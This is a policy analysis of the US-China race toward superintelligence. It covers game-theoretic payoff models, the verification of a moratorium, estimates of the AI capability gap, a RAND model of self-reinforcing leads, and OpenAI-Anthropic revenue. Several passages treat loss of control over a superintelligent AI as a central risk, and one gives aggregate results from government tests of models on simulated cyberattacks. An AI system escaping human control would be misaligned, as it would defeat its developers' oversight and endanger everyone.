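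Rivals could also use sabotage, or even missiles, to stop a leader's project. The more decisive they expect the lead to be, the stronger their reason to attack. Some researchers want to base a deterrence system on this threat, in which no country builds superintelligence because others would stop any attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study, but they worry that it could lead to nuclear war if one side misjudged what was happening in a data center.

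An intelligence explosion might produce a large lead before anyone could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. This answers the claim that an intelligence explosion guarantees victory, but a country that thought it could keep control might still take the risk.

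Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize their case with payoffs whose order matters more than their size. Supporters of racing might give a lone racer 4, two countries that both hold back 3 each, two racers 2 each, and a country left behind 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for two racers to 1 each because of the dangers of racing, and the payoff for a lone racer to 3 because domination is uncertain.

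They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance, because with these payoffs a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, racing and restraint now both yield a payoff of 3, and if its rival races, racing still yields 1 and restraint yields 0.

Their case therefore depends on further arguments. They point out that human extinction could be worse than domination by a rival, which would count against racing even if the rival races. They also think a country can influence its rival's choice. They cite a 2025 finding by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that neither public rhetoric nor evidence of investment showed China to be racing toward AGI. If that was right, an American push to reach AGI first could have led China to start racing.

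### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a race and argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating. They assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive.

The first danger is war. If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenseless, it would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Spying could reduce that danger by letting China keep up, but then the United States would lose its lead. Katzke and Futerman discuss three ways a country could avoid this problem. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no reason to race. The country might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely for such a large project. Its rivals might think they could win, but that requires a race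 so close that nobody has time for safety.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its own AI. A system able to defeat the world's strongest militaries would also threaten the country that built it, and the sudden leap needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to develop ways to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people directing it could overpower their own government, which would defeat the purpose of a race to protect democracy.

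Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, the kind of game shown in the middle column of the RAND table. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country would therefore rather hold back, as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

These payoffs assume that even a lone racer does badly, which supporters of racing dispute. Katzke and Futerman also admit that a country might rationally take a risk with everyone's survival. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it would go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

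### When a moratorium serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a selfish country preferred to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophic loss of control harms everyone by C. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

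Take two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, where W is 1. With the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider, their formulas give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, either mutual racing or a mutual pause is stable, so the outcome depends on trust.
- If C is above about 8.9, each country pauses even if the other races.

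If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, so that W is 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. As in RAND's game, a smaller first-mover advantage makes restraint easier.

A large lead creates a different problem. Suppose W is 1, C is 2, and the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both countries paused. The leader then prefers to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway, but the follower prefers to race because that is its best chance of overtaking.

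The model probably makes a pause look too attractive, because in it a country that pauses and then wins faces no risk of catastrophe. A real pause might end before anyone had learned to control superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing polls, experts' warnings and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. Later events support this less clearly. Romoser and colleagues reported that in September 2026 Trump defended minimal regulation even after the heads of leading AI companies had endorsed a coordinated slowdown.

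### The problem of verification

Supporters of racing can accept that both sides would be better off holding back and still refuse to hold back first. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." RAND's game supports part of this objection, because a country in the game always wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

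In RAND's game, the probability that a rival is holding back must be at least the gain from accelerating divided by c for a country to hold back too. In the middle column of the table, this is 0.4 divided by 1, or 40%. A similar calculation with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs gives about 11%. In the table's first column, the result is 160%, so no amount of confidence is enough. Verification can solve a problem of trust, but if racing is the better choice even against a rival that holds back, an agreement also needs penalties.

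Katzke and Futerman think verification could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but that may not stay true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually make it possible to push AI beyond its current frontier without huge data centers. They raise this as a problem for sabotage, but smaller projects would also be harder for inspectors to find. They add that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to deter a major power.

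China would also have to want the agreement. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue between the US and Chinese governments that covers model testing and serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

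Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing. The United States could try this without trusting China at the start, but its lead would have to last longer than the negotiations.

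## Whether a lead in AI lasts

The United States has led China in AI for years, but it has not kept any particular capability to itself for long. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single score for each AI model. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. By comparison, competitors took an average of 3.4 years to enter the market after major product innovations from 1967 to 1986.

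Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with the three months it had found in October 2025. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the lag for any single model is approximate.

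The gap in ability between two countries' AI can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Suppose AI ability doubles every year on some scale. A country with a seven-month lead then has AI about 1.5 times as capable as its rival's. If progress speeds up and ability doubles every four months, the same seven-month lead makes its AI about 3.4 times as capable.

### Why estimates of the gap disagree

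The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated in May that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for developers to prepare.

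| CAISI's test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The two models look almost equal on the first two tests because neither has much room to improve. The gap is much larger on the harder tests. CAISI's overall scores imply that if DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

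Some news reports give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3%. These figures call for caution because neither translates directly into months, and a small percentage can conceal a large difference on hard tasks.

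Estimates of the lead also change whenever someone releases a model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) cited reports, including one from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which found that China appeared to be erasing the American lead.

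By late November the outlook had changed again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

All of these estimates compare released models. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, pointed out that the rankings of Kimi K3 left out Anthropic's Mythos, which was not yet public. The American lead may therefore have been larger than the rankings showed, although Chinese companies may also have had unreleased models.

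### What shortens a lead

As in other industries, followers in AI can read a leader's research and hire its staff. If the leader releases its model's weights, they can also start from the finished product. A chemical company copying a rival's process still has to build a plant, but an AI developer can download a model in hours and begin to modify it.

Followers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means asking a model large numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Axios reported that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of doing this with millions of exchanges. In terms of the learning curve, distillation is a spillover that the leader cannot easily stop while it sells access to its model.

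Reaching a given level of ability also takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about a fifth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. R1 still scored about 14 points higher. A follower that waits can therefore use much less computation than the pioneer did, even if it trains its model from scratch.

China also has many companies that might catch up. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If one Chinese company chooses a poor technical approach, another may choose a better one. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for coding agents weeks before Kimi K3 appeared.

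### What could lengthen a lead

Computing power is the clearest American advantage. Developers need it to train models, run experiments and serve customers, and export controls have limited China's access to the most advanced chips. But smugglers have supplied Chinese companies with restricted chips, and those companies have also learned to get more out of the computing power they have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored only five points lower. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the ratio could be well off.

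Revenue can extend a lead if the leader spends it on more chips and research. A close follower makes this harder by charging less. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and Axios argued that such competition threatened American companies' prices and the case for their huge investments in data centers.

An intelligence explosion is the most important way a lead could last, because it would give the leader an advantage that followers could not get by copying last year's methods. The leader could also use its best model internally for months before releasing it, and until then rivals would have none of its answers to train on. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the history of leads since 2023 will be a weaker guide to the future.

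### How much does being first matter?

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments should not give up safety rules to stay ahead, because the resulting lead would disappear within months while the danger would last. Abiri's main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

The evidence supports part of this argument. Chinese companies catch up with particular models quickly, but American companies have kept producing new ones, so the overall lead has lasted longer than Abiri's figures suggest. The percentages have the same weaknesses as the later ones from Bloomberg Intelligence and China Daily. Even a lead of a few months could be valuable if its holder could do something important in that time.

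Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, expects having the best AI model to matter for cybersecurity, espionage and some advanced research, but thinks most users can manage with much less. In an interview for *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he said that the race has no finish line and compared AI models to ever-faster cars. A racing driver needs the fastest one, but most people gain nothing from a car that can go 500 miles an hour instead of 100.

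Furman also doubts that one company will dominate the market. Facebook was more useful to people whose friends were already on it, but one person can use ChatGPT while a friend uses Anthropic's Claude. Switching between chatbots has also been fairly easy so far. Network effects and switching costs, two of the main sources of first-mover advantage, are therefore weak for chatbots, although a company that builds its software around one supplier's model may find it harder to switch.

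Kimi K3 had nearly caught up with the best models in general rankings but was still far behind them in tests of cyberattacks, which fits Furman's view that the top model matters most in security. In a preliminary assessment, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best models gained the most serious level of control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

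A lead in AI cybersecurity capabilities may not last long. Before the open-weight model Kimi K3 came out, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier in this area by four to seven months, down from an earlier estimate of six to ten months. Kimi K3 completed a full simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which suggests that a model behind the frontier can still damage a poorly defended network.

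### When a lead would feed on itself

So far, the American lead has neither disappeared nor clearly begun to compound. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models what would have to change for a temporary lead in AGI to become permanent. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it concerns income and resources, which a country might or might not turn into military power.

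The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. If hardware is plentiful, it does not limit use, and four numbers determine whether the first two gaps close or widen once the initial head start is over:

- β is how much wider use improves the technology, because developers learn from it.
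- ρ is how much better technology increases use.
- λx is the rate at which the technology gap would close by itself, as the follower imitates the leader.
- λz is the rate at which the gap in use would close by itself.

Sytsma writes the two closing rates as negative numbers, but the signs cancel when one multiplies them, so it is simpler to treat both as positive here. The equations are then:

- Yearly change in the technology gap = β × (gap in use) − λx × (technology gap)
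- Yearly change in the gap in use = ρ × (technology gap) − λz × (gap in use)

If the technology gap is 1, the gap in use settles at ρ/λz, where the two terms in the second equation balance. This gap in use adds βρ/λz a year to the technology gap, while imitation removes λx. The lead therefore compounds if βρ is greater than λxλz.

The table applies this test to three of Sytsma's scenarios.

| Scenario | βρ | λxλz | Result over 20 years |
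|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | The follower catches up |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | The gap lasts but stays limited |
| Flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | The gap becomes enormous |

In the scaling wall scenario, a lead halves roughly every four years. In the flywheel scenario, if hardware never ran short, a 10% lead would grow to about 21% after one year and 47% after two, and the leader would be more than 20 times ahead after five. Much of that growth comes from wide use of AI, so Ding's argument about diffusion is relevant to how a lead could last.

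The stable gap passes the test for compounding but does not explode, because a shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI. A shortage can also help the leader, though. With more income, the leader can buy more chips and build more data centers, which lets it use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. If it reinvests enough, the poorer follower cannot afford the scarce hardware it needs to catch up.

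If AI can improve itself, the technology gap in the model tends to widen on its own, so imitation no longer limits it and the leader does not need a strong flywheel.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap kept widening in about 80% of them. In about half of the 4,000 runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of those runs.

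Those shares depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities of real-world outcomes. Sytsma drew the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. Values above zero represent self-improvement, so the choice of range alone puts it in 62.5% of draws.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs probably included self-improvement, and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so runs, or about 5%, reached that gap. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-improvement a 10% chance would therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time instead of 51%.

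A run can count as "diverged" even if the gap is small. More than a quarter of all runs diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, and in those runs the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but had little effect on whether the follower eventually caught up. When investment could adjust quickly, extending the head start from three months to 24 raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, while the share in which the gap closed stayed close to 20%. This weakens the case for racing to add a few months to a lead, at least if imitation is strong enough to close it anyway. But if the feedback is strong, even a three-month head start can be enough to create a lasting lead.

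Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income reached five times its own. A medium-strength package of measures to restrict the leader's chips, learning and investment prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the runs without self-improvement. With self-improvement, it worked in only 6%.

Lasting dominance may be easier in the model than in reality because the model assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely, that companies can deploy it reliably, and that nobody loses control of it. It also assumes that the follower catches up at the same rate however far behind it falls. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, a lead that grows without limit in the model would instead level off, though perhaps at a very high level. The values of β and ρ are guesses, since no economy has yet used AGI.

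### OpenAI and Anthropic

Competition between American laboratories tests more directly whether the first mover stays ahead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, followed with Claude in 2023.

OpenAI had more than twice Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but much less than Anthropic a year later. Over that year, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI's almost tripled to $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

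Anthropic also had the top-ranked public model, Claude Fable 5.2. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

The revenue figures are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue when a partner such as a cloud company sells access to its models, while OpenAI does not. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) explained that counting such sales in full had raised one estimate of OpenAI's annualized revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion. If the same adjustment applied to the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's.

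Profit would be a better measure of success, as it is for other pioneers, and neither company had yet succeeded by that measure. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, and OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI's larger loss may partly reflect investments that will pay off later. But despite OpenAI's early start with ChatGPT, Anthropic overtook it in revenue within four years.
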